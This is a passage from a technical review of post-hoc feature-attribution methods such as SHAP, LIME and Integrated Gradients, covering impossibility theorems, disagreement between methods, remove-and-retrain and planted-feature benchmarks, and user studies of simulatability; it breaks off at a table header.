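| Occlusion | Switches features off one at a time | Outputs |
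| LIME | Switches sets of features off, favouring copies close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Switches sets of features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

Krishna and colleagues found close agreement within two pairs of gradient methods. These pairs agree because plain gradient is the limiting case of SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input is the limiting case of Integrated Gradients.

No single line approximates a curved model well in every neighbourhood. For example, the gradient of f(x) = x² at x = 1 is 2. The line through (1, 1) with that slope predicts 1.2 at x = 1.1, where the true value is 1.21, but it predicts −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. The average slope between 0 and 1 is 1, and the line through (1, 1) with that slope is exact at x = 0 but predicts only 1.1 at x = 1.1.

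Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a "no free lunch" theorem. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, there is always another where it does badly, with an error at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear model could achieve. Looking for the best method without first specifying a neighbourhood is therefore futile. As a minimum test, they suggest that a method should recover a linear model exactly. Passing this test does not guarantee that the method will explain a nonlinear model well. The theory does not cover some popular methods, including Grad-CAM.

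Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy groups such choices under five headings: how the method represents a missing feature, which baseline it uses, which path it takes from the baseline to the input, how it alters the input, and what total it preserves as it passes scores back through a network. Every method makes at least one of these choices. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies to report with their attributions. The checklist would let readers see which question a score answers, though that may not be the question they need answered.

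### What a score does not imply about changing a feature

People who read attributions often want to know what would happen if something changed. A refused applicant wonders whether a higher income would help, and a developer wonders whether the model reacts to a time stamp. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine whether attributions can settle such questions. Their main results concern methods with two properties:

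- **Completeness.** The scores sum to the difference between the output for this case and the average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorems also require a rich class of models, roughly one whose members can take any shape near the case in question and vary freely further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Finally, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as it nearly always does.

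A hypothetical model with one feature shows why completeness causes trouble. An applicant earns 50,000 euros, the baseline income is 20,000, and the model's approval score is 0.6 at the higher income and 0.4 at the lower one. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. The score might rise steadily with income, so that earning more would raise it further. Or it might peak at 40,000 and already be falling at 50,000, perhaps because few high earners in the training data took out this kind of loan. Earning more would then lower the score, but the attribution would still be +0.2.

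An attribution of 0 can be misleading in the same way. If the approval score is 0.6 at both incomes but dips in between and climbs steeply through 50,000, income gets an attribution of 0 even though a small raise would change the score a lot.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour near the applicant and any number, some model in the class behaves that way and receives that number as its attribution. One can build such a model by leaving the curve unchanged near the applicant and bending it elsewhere until the difference from the baseline equals the chosen number. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because income must receive the same score as before in a model that responds only to income.

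The main theorem follows from this. Suppose that a user has some rule for turning an attribution into a verdict, such as "positive means that raising the feature raises the output". Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of a correct verdict among models whose output rises, and sensitivity its lowest chance among models whose output falls. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0 = 1. No rule based only on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher sum. The same bound applies to deciding whether the model reacts to a feature at all, which someone looking for a spurious feature needs to know.

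Bilodeau and colleagues show that an explanation can fail at the input it is meant to explain. This is a stronger result than the one by Han and colleagues, who show that it must fail somewhere.

Their example from practice is an analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it requires features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either uses a criterion or doesn't. The inference is still unsafe because a Shapley value is an average, so a criterion that helps in combination with some criteria and harms with others can have a value of zero.

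The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show how often users would go wrong with the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence on this, the first of which is mathematical. For a family of simple curves, a · xⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a bell curve, they prove that, with a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

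The second is an experiment on eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, with ten neural networks for each. For 20 test cases per network, Bilodeau and colleagues varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They recorded whether higher values raised the output and whether the output changed by an unusually large amount, then checked how well the attributions predicted both. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance almost everywhere. Plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on only some of the table datasets. On images, every method was close to chance.

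The results were similar whether a feature changed by 10% or by up to half of its range, so SHAP's disadvantage was not limited to local questions, which suit gradients. The image results carry less weight because the features were single pixels, and hardly anyone wants to know what happens if one pixel gets brighter. For tables, the experiment is good evidence that a SHAP chart is a poor guide to what an applicant should change.

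Several things escape the theorem. If the model is linear, practically any method identifies its behaviour. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, by definition. And anyone who can run the model can simply change the feature and look at the result. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if there is a known limit L on how fast the output can change. To detect whether changes of up to δ in one feature can move the output by ε, n runs at random values give a test with no false alarms and

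sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a sensitivity above 90%. Ten features that may act together, such as the pixels of a watermark, require about 20,000 runs, and this requirement grows exponentially with the number of such features.

Direct testing therefore takes little computation when only a few features are in question, and a bank could easily tell an applicant whether a higher income would have changed the decision. Direct testing doesn't identify which features to test. A developer can use attributions for that and then test each suggested feature directly, without needing the guarantee that the theorem rules out.

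### When an explanation narrows down the model

Bilodeau and colleagues test attributions against particular questions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) apply a much lower standard in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asking only whether an explanation reveals anything at all about how the model treats other cases. The 30 November 2026 version of their paper covers models for tabular data.

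The definition starts from what the user already knows about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree. Seeing the prediction leaves only the trees that make this prediction for this case, and seeing the explanation leaves only those that would also produce this explanation. The explanation is *informative* if it rules out some behaviour on other cases that the prediction alone allowed. More exactly, for a large enough random sample of other cases, there must be some chance that the explanation excludes a combination of outputs on the sample that the prediction alone allowed.

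For a linear model, the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function, so the gradient is as informative as possible. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but rules out no models that the prediction hadn't already ruled out. Even an explanation that rules out some models may reveal nothing about the model's outputs on other inputs. A decision tree's output changes in steps, for example, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Observing a zero gradient rules out trees with a step at exactly that input, but the remaining trees can still produce all the outputs on other inputs that were possible before.

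For differentiable functions in general, gradients are uninformative because the slope at a single point can change without changing anything else that matters. Any function that makes the right prediction can be given a wiggle around the applicant that is narrow enough to miss every other case in the sample and has any slope at its centre. Even a function that stays very close to a straight line everywhere can have any gradient at a given point.

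Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't solve this. The gradient becomes informative only if how fast the slope can change is also limited, because the slope at one point then constrains the outputs nearby. Similarly, gradients are uninformative for the class of all polynomials, but informative if both the degree and the coefficients are bounded.

SHAP calculates its scores by combining some of the applicant's values with other people's. This makes it look safer, because it draws on the model's behaviour far from the applicant. But apart from the model's overall average, the scores depend only on inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If the features are continuous quantities, such as precise income, a random other person shares none. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore fit every other person in the sample, using tiny leaves that avoid the inputs SHAP relies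 on, and still produce the required scores.

This holds even for a model that just adds up one tree per feature. In such a model, a person's SHAP scores correctly measure how much each feature contributed to their prediction, but they give no information about anyone else, because income, for example, may contribute a completely different amount when it is slightly higher.

SHAP becomes informative when tree depth is limited. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. If all of them are needed to produce the outputs on a sample, the SHAP scores can no longer be adjusted, so some combinations of outputs become impossible. This is weak reassurance for large models, because the argument requires a sample with more cases than leaves, and a tree of depth 30 can have more than a billion leaves. Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much information an explanation carries to future work.

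According to another of their theorems, if one gradient or SHAP explanation is uninformative for a class of models, then so is any finite number of them. The theorem concerns what can be known for certain, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the common practice of averaging SHAP scores over many cases to understand a model as a whole. It counts even contrived functions as possible, and ordinary training may hardly ever produce the trees and wiggles in the proofs. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet cover users who rule out models as improbable.

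The SHAP result for trees also assumes continuous features, but 13 of the 20 features in the German credit data are categorical, such as the type of housing. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on the cells of a fixed grid, which is close to this case. They give an exception, when two features are always equal. SHAP then depends on the model's outputs for combinations of values that never occur, and changing those outputs can produce any SHAP scores without changing any real prediction.

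They still write that explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional unjustified conclusion may do little harm. They are concerned about high-risk and legal uses, where the recipient needs to rely on the conclusion. For these uses, they recommend supplying further information with the explanation, such as how complex the model is or how stable its output is near the input. Even then, they regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

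### Whether agreement brings faithfulness

If disagreement has identifiable causes, one can try to remove them, but this won't always tell people what they need to know. In the one-feature income model, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give income a score of +0.2 when they use a baseline of 20,000, yet the applicant still can't tell whether earning more would help.

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) penalise a network during training for differences between its plain-gradient and Integrated Gradients attributions. On Californian housing data, this raised the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order from 87% to 96%. Agreement also improved between methods not used in training, for example from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. The networks lost some accuracy, less than two percentage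 points on an electricity dataset, but still did better than a linear model.

A network could learn to satisfy the penalty by making its attributions meaningless. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features unrelated to the outcome. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of them in its top five in 11.8% of cases after normal training and 9.1% after training for agreement. A random ranking would do so in over 98% of cases. With SmoothGrad on data from a bank's marketing campaign, training for agreement reduced the figure from 43.1% to under 1%.

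The test shows that the attributions had not become arbitrary, but not whether they ranked the useful features correctly. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable, and they did not test whether people make better judgements with these models. They did find that the networks became more nearly linear, which is probably the real gain. If the slope is almost the same all the way from the baseline to the input, the gradient and the average gradient must be similar, and either one describes the model over a wider range. However, near-linearity alone was not enough, since a standard technique that made the networks equally linear barely improved agreement.

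This remedy changes the model, so it can't help someone who has to explain a decision that an existing model has already made. It also lets developers influence what explanations show. Günther and colleagues cite work on building models whose explanations always look harmless, and agreement between methods would not protect against that.

GRANITE, the method by Herbinger and colleagues, keeps the model unchanged and divides the data into regions where the explanations agree. In the example with 3 · X₁ · X₂, it splits the cases by X₂. The effect of X₁ is 3 · X₁ among cases with X₂ = 1 and −3 · X₁ among the others. Within each region, the pure and full effects are the same.

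Herbinger and colleagues also applied GRANITE to a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The effect of the hour looked unclear until GRANITE separated working days, when the effect peaks in the rush hours, from days off, when it peaks in the afternoon. After up to three successive splits, which produce at most eight regions, between 2% and 16% of the original disagreement remained, depending on the type of model and the kind of disagreement.

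Agreement is more meaningful here than in the other proposals, because the cause of the disagreement is known. If the pure and full effects match throughout a region, interactions have little influence on the model's predictions there. The explanation "on working days, demand peaks in the rush hours" is also more useful than an average that describes no single day. But the scores now compare a case with others in its region, so the baseline has changed along with the answer. Where effects change gradually, GRANITE may need many regions, which makes the result harder to read. And a model without any interactions can still have a curve like the one for income, so the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues still applies when the effects agree within a region.

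*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side, together with if-then rules extracted from the same random forest. The tool doesn't try to reduce disagreement. In the German credit data, all three methods and the rules linked savings of under 100 marks to bad credit. For "other installment plans", the three attribution methods agreed with one another but the rules pointed in the opposite direction, so someone who compared only the attribution methods would have seen no reason for caution.

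However, the rules may not have been right. XALIGN counts how many rules mention a value, and it counts each rule equally whether the rule applies to hundreds of applicants or very few. The conflict is a reason to run the model with and without the instalment plans, which would settle what the model does with them. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues also warn that agreement doesn't make a model correct, fair or causally valid.

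Three experts tried the tool, with no other tool for comparison. All three agreed it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction. The other two were unsure. The meteorologist, who knew least about explanation methods, found it hardest to connect the rules with the attributions. Such users would probably need a plain statement with each panel of the question it addresses, because a difference between two heat maps doesn't show whether a baseline, an interaction or an error caused it.

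## Tests on models whose important features are known

Nobody knows which features a model trained on ordinary data used, so researchers can't check its attributions directly. They either use indirect measures that don't require this knowledge, or build models for which they have at least some of it.

### Deleting features and retraining

One indirect measure compares attributions with the features people consider important. This measures plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model, because a model may reach the right label in a way that no person would. Sarpong and Commey describe a text benchmark on which methods that scored well on other measures often missed the words people had marked as evidence. The methods may have failed, or the models may have used other words.

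A more popular measure is how far the model's performance falls when the features with the largest attributions are deleted. Xu and colleagues used it for their merged rankings. A large fall is supposed to mean that the method found the features the model relied on. But a photo with grey holes where features were deleted is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

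Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a network's accuracy falls because altered images look unfamiliar. Their network recognised 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet photos. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photos altered in the same way got 63.53% right. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information a network needs, and the fall to 0.5% was mostly due to the photos' unfamiliar appearance.

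The deletion test also gives the wrong score to features that can substitute for each other, such as the home and the guarantor in the OR model. Zhou and colleagues point out that it scores whichever one it deletes first as useless.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They deleted the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measured their accuracy. Plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, but a version that squares the gradients before averaging did far better than random.

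However, retraining produces a different network from the one that the attributions describe. If the original model relies on one of two equally informative features, the retrained network can switch to the other and keep its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues note that ROAR would then score a correct attribution as wrong. Hooker and colleagues recommend deleting different amounts of the input, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant feature is gone.

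A retrained network can also learn to identify the class from the shape of the deleted area, for example if a method always deletes a bird-shaped patch from pictures of birds. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant, ROAD, that fills the deleted area with noisy values interpolated from the surrounding pixels to make its shape harder to recognise.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a deeper problem: ROAR measures which features are informative in the data, and these need not be the ones the model used. Their counterexample has two features, A and B, of which only A predicts the label. Some models use A and others use B, and a faithful method ranks whichever one the model uses first. A method that always ranks A first gets a better ROAR score, because deleting A always destroys the retrained network's accuracy.

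On three image datasets, Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps without using the model or the image. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Blurring can't add information about the model, but this alone doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because smoothing a noisy estimate can bring it closer to the truth. A comparison of two random deletions is stronger evidence. On photos of birds, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy after half of the pixels were deleted at random, but only 28% after a single random rectangle of the same area was deleted. Neither deletion uses knowledge of the model, so a method can gain a large advantage just by producing compact blobs.

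Research on language models still relies on deletion tests. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), a new method beats a simpler one in all 40 deletion tests on two question-answering datasets, and the paper concludes that the new method better captures the models' causal reasoning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a deletion test is valid only if the model's training included inputs with missing parts. Most language models were not trained on text with masked words, so some of the measured effect may occur because the altered text is unfamiliar.

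### Sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested only whether an attribution map changes when the model does, since a map that stays the same can't be explaining anything the network learned. In one test, they replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. In another, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

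The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using a model.

Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input had mixed results. When Adebayo and colleagues took the signs of the attributions into account, the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation fell to about zero almost at once. But both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so a bird's outline stayed visible even when the network was largely random. A person judging by eye could easily have mistaken these maps for real explanations.

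Whether Guided Backprop passes a sanity check depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed. In an image with a single object, a faithful map and an edge map may highlight the same thing. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is faithful, since a map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong features.

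### Planting a feature

A stronger test needs a model that is known to rely on a particular feature. Adding a watermark to all the cancer images isn't enough, because the model might ignore it and use the tissue. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier experiment, in which the background of each photo revealed whether it showed a dog or a bird. A network could do well using the foreground, the background or both, so it was unclear which the attributions should highlight.

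Their own procedure rules this out:

1. Take photos of two bird species that are hard to tell apart, such as two kinds of tern, and replace the species labels with coin tosses. The bird in a photo no longer predicts its label.
2. Alter every photo that has the new positive label, for instance with a watermark, and leave the others unchanged.
3. Train a network on these photos and keep it only if its accuracy on new photos is above 95%. A network that ignored the alteration could expect just 50%.
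4. Compute what share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, falls on the region where the alteration can appear:

Attr% = Σ |score| inside the region / Σ |score| over the whole image

Only the alteration predicts the label, so Zhou and colleagues expect a share close to 100%. They count the region in unaltered photos too, because a network can rely on the absence of a watermark.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks of a standard type, ResNet-34, each using one of five image alterations: blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe with random pixels, or a watermark. They then tested plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the 70 per cent of networks that passed the accuracy threshold.

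None of the methods consistently placed close to 100% of their attribution on the altered region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. Random scores would average 40%. Pixels in the region therefore received, on average, a little over three times as much attribution from SHAP as pixels elsewhere, but nearly a third of the total still fell on pixels that could not help to predict the label.

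The results depended heavily on the alteration. Methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so a map may mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction. Zhou and colleagues also followed the networks during training. As accuracy rises, a network must be relying more on the alteration, but attribution to the alteration increased clearly and consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP also worked better on watermarks in larger type, though developers need the most help with faults they can hardly see.

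In a further experiment, they kept each original label with probability r, between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise flipped it. The higher r is, the more a network can use the bird itself. They calculated that, for a near-perfect network, the Shapley value of the altered region should be at least 1.5 − r of the total, or 0.7 when r is 0.8. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as one would expect. Its attribution to the other alterations showed no such trend, although SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

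### How much the planted features prove

These results are good evidence that a developer can't rely on a heat map to reveal whatever a network is using. They are weaker evidence that heat maps are useless, because the standard of 100% is much stricter than many uses require. Suppose a watermark's region covers 5% of an image and receives 30% of the attribution. The method fails the test badly, but the region would stand out because it receives six times the attribution its area would suggest, and a developer would probably look into it. SHAP also did best on features like the time stamp on the X-rays.

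The standard itself has a subtler problem. High accuracy shows that the alteration determines the predicted *class*, but most attribution methods explain a *score*. A network might get every label right yet be 99% confident with one background and 90% confident with another. A method that gave the background some attribution would then be describing the network correctly. Zhou and colleagues allow that predictions may depend on uninformative features, but argue that methods should not highlight features that contribute nothing to performance. This is reasonable if the goal is to find the source of a model's success, but not every attribution method is designed for that purpose.

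The networks were also small by current standards, and Zhou and colleagues trained each one from scratch on 2,000 photos. They used a fast gradient-based version of SHAP and mostly default settings, so other configurations might do better or worse.

Their practical advice still holds despite these objections. Before analysing a real model, developers should train one that is certain to rely on a known feature and test the planned method on it. If the method can't find a time stamp that the test model must be using, its failure to flag time stamps in the real model is no evidence that the real model ignores them. This partly answers the third step of the sceptical argument, that users can't tell which method is right. They can find out which one works for a given kind of model and fault, provided that they have thought of the fault.

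Which attribution method performs best can depend on the standard used. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photos of places such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the place. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy to chance, while the place network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. We can therefore expect a dog to get more attribution in the object network than in the place network, even without knowing exactly how much it should get.

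Among the heat-map methods, Grad-CAM showed this contrast most clearly. Plain gradient showed little contrast, but it was nearly as good as Grad-CAM at giving a pasted object less attribution than the scenery it covered. Yang and Kim also computed dog-like patches that left a network's output almost unchanged. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradient gave such a patch much more attribution than the scenery beneath it in over 80% of images. Yang and Kim conclude that users should choose a method based on which errors matter most in their application. They did not test SHAP or LIME, so their ranking doesn't contradict that of Zhou and colleagues.

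### Planted words

Zhou and colleagues ran similar tests on text, but with two kinds of model that produce their own explanations. These explanations aren't post-hoc in the strict sense, so the results aren't direct evidence for or against SHAP or LIME.

Many language models use attention, which gives each word a weight, and people often read these weights as attributions. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, so only the articles could predict the label. They trained a network that predicted over 97% of the labels correctly. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. Over eleven training runs, they received 10.3% on average.

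The network's design may explain this. It mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's representation before it assigns attention, so it can detect an article's influence by attending to the word next to the article. The attention weights may therefore accurately show which positions inside the network mattered and still be a poor guide to which words did. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), earlier work found attention-based attributions accurate for some newer text-generating models and highly inaccurate for others.

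*Rationale models* have two parts, a selector that picks some of the words and a classifier that sees only those words. On the same reviews, they selected the articles almost perfectly, except for one version that tended to pick the first few words when it was allowed to select very few. Zhou and colleagues then tied the articles to the label in only one half of each review. The models still selected almost only articles, but they included some from the irrelevant half and missed some from the relevant half. A reader could not tell which of the selected words the classifier used.

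Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (*Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, 2021) tested post-hoc methods on text in a more realistic way. They kept the original film reviews and online comments with their correct labels, and added 20% more examples in which invented words determined the label. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In the others, a word did so only if another word was also present, or the label depended on the order of two words. The models therefore had to learn both the ordinary task and the shortcut.

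To check that the models had learned the shortcut, Bastings and colleagues tested them on texts where only the shortcut predicted the label. The models got at least 99.7% right, while models trained on the original data alone got 50%. The researchers then tested whether the attribution methods ranked the shortcut words highest.

Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even with simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Small technical choices, such as which baseline to use and whether to explain the model's probability or the raw score behind it, made a large difference. These results are a reason to be wary of general verdicts on "Integrated Gradients" or "the gradient", including those from the image tests.

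### Features that nobody suspects

Planting faults in a model tests an attribution method only on faults the developer thinks of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied faults the developer has not anticipated. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a spurious feature.

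They verified the reliance directly by adding the feature to images from other classes. If the prediction switched to the class with the spurious feature in more than 85% of cases, the network counted as flawed. If it switched in fewer than 10%, for all three features, the network counted as normal. They then compared attribution maps with an index of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

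| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network, image with tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, image with tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Image without tag: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

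The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they also highlight it considerably when the network doesn't. For dog photos, plain gradient's map matched the tag alone more closely for the normal network (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). All the methods did poorly with the blurred background.

The last row concerns a developer who has no images with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault. The two networks' maps did differ for three of the four methods, since their similarities were below 0.4, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. But a developer normally has only one network, and so has no normal network to compare it with. Even with both maps, they would need to know how much the maps of two normal networks differ to judge whether the difference indicated a fault.

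Having no tagged images is also a harsh condition. If the cancer centre stamps its X-rays, a test set from the same source will contain stamped X-rays, and a developer who looks through enough heat maps may notice that they highlight the stamp. A direct test would then show whether the attribution was a false alarm. The method is most likely to fail if the feature is hard to see, like the blur, or if the test images come from another source.

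Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants were warned about possible spurious features. Among those who were not warned, the median rating of the flawed model was 3 for people who saw SmoothGrad maps and 4 for people who saw only predictions. The lower rating is an improvement, but 3 is only the middle of the scale, and the warning did not change the SmoothGrad median. Only participants who were warned and used TCAV, a method that tests a network for concepts the user names, gave the flawed model a median rating of 2.

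Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticised the similarity index in a reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. In their own trial, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the correct answer, where a perfect map scores 1. They replaced both the index and the human observer with a classifier. For each of three artifacts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on heat maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each.

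With Integrated Gradients, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and 99% to 100% on another. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the second set, it succeeded even with images that lacked the artifact and belonged to unaffected classes, although a person would see nothing unusual in the attribution maps for those images.

Heat maps can therefore contain information about a hidden fault that people miss. But the classifier had learned from many networks with that same fault, and a developer who could build such a collection would already suspect it. The result would be more useful if a classifier trained on some artifacts could detect others.

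### Newer benchmarks

Tests with planted features leave some doubt about what else a trained network does, and synthetic data doesn't remove it. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) generated data from simple logical rules and derived the correct attributions from those rules. In one dataset, only the first of two unrelated features determines the label. A random forest predicted the label perfectly, yet its own importance measure assigned 16% to the irrelevant feature. In another, both features matter equally under the rule, but the forest's measure split the importance 69 to 31. The paper criticises SHAP for always favouring one feature over the other, but with a forest like this, unequal scores may accurately describe the model.

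Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid the problem by setting the weights of small networks by hand, so that each network follows exactly the intended rule. Each network has one behaviour that might confuse an attribution method. In one, a feature cancels the effect of another, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature meaningless. In another, the value zero is itself important, as with a heart rate of zero. Methods that multiply by the input may give such a feature a score of zero. The benchmark also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements a method, a source of disagreement that no theory of attribution would predict.

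Even complete knowledge of a model doesn't always determine a single correct attribution score. XAI-Units sets expected attributions for networks that compute OR, but in the OR model for loans, 0 and 1/2 were both correct answers to different questions. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines true importance by intervening on parts of the input, which is also a choice about which question to answer. A method that scores low on such a benchmark may be wrong, or it may measure something different. A known model can still show beyond dispute that a method has highlighted a feature the model ignores completely, or missed the only feature the model uses.

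The newer benchmarks have not identified a single best method either. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares methods on tabular data under controlled conditions and finds that none is consistently best. It recommends that automated modelling software let users choose the method and see how faithful it was in tests.

Few tests with known answers exist for large language models. XAI-Units includes a text dataset with planted trigger phrases that can be used with them. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examines 116 features that represent patterns in a language model's internal activity, and compares their attributions with the effects of manipulating each feature directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions were only weakly related to the size of the effect, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.28, and showed no significant relation to its direction.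 In the linear version of the test, the two methods gave identical results, so a user who ran both would have found perfect agreement but still not known which way a feature pushed the model.

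## Experiments on whether people can predict the model better

A person can read an accurate attribution without learning anything about the model. Researchers therefore measure *simulatability*, which is how well a person can predict a model's output on new inputs. In a typical experiment, one group studies some of the model's predictions with attributions, while another group, the *AI-only control*, studies the same predictions without them. Both groups then guess the model's output on new inputs. A guess is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong, so the correct guess for a husky that the model mistakes for a wolf is "wolf".

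People who guess the model's outputs well have probably worked out some of the rules it follows, which would help a developer foresee where it will fail. Guessing well doesn't show that they also make better decisions with the model's help.

### Why the test should hide the attributions

Attributions often reveal the model's prediction. Anyone who can add up the bars on a SHAP chart, for instance, can work it out. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's outputs from tables with five features, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. All the students who saw signed attributions ended up comparing the total length of the bars on each side, often looking only at the longest ones. This works well when there is a chart to read, but it doesn't require understanding how the model uses features such as alcohol content.

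In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) therefore showed participants heat maps only while they were learning. In the test, participants saw new images without maps and had to apply whatever rule they had worked out.

A second problem is that people may study an image more carefully because it comes with a heat map. To check for this, Colin and colleagues gave a third group uninformative maps, which highlighted the eye-catching parts of each image and were computed without the classifier. If only the real maps help, extra attention can't be the reason.

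### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They excluded anyone who failed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions or an attention check, which left 723 people across three tasks. Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups had different attribution methods, one had uninformative maps and one was an AI-only control.

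Participants went through three rounds. In each round, they studied five images with the model's predictions and then guessed its predictions for seven new ones. They could look back at the round's five examples during the test, so they did not have to rely on memory. The score for each method is

utility = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

combined over the three rounds. A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

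The tasks represent three reasons for wanting an explanation:

- **Finding a bias.** A classifier that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Ribeiro and colleagues had used the same kind of classifier to demonstrate LIME. It was wrong about half of the images shown, so participants could not succeed by naming the animal.
- **Learning an expert's strategy.** A classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that have no obvious difference in shape. Participants had to notice finer details, such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
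- **Understanding errors.** A standard ImageNet classifier often confused red foxes with kit foxes. Again, half of its predictions were wrong.

These are the utility scores, with those significantly better than the AI-only control in bold:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
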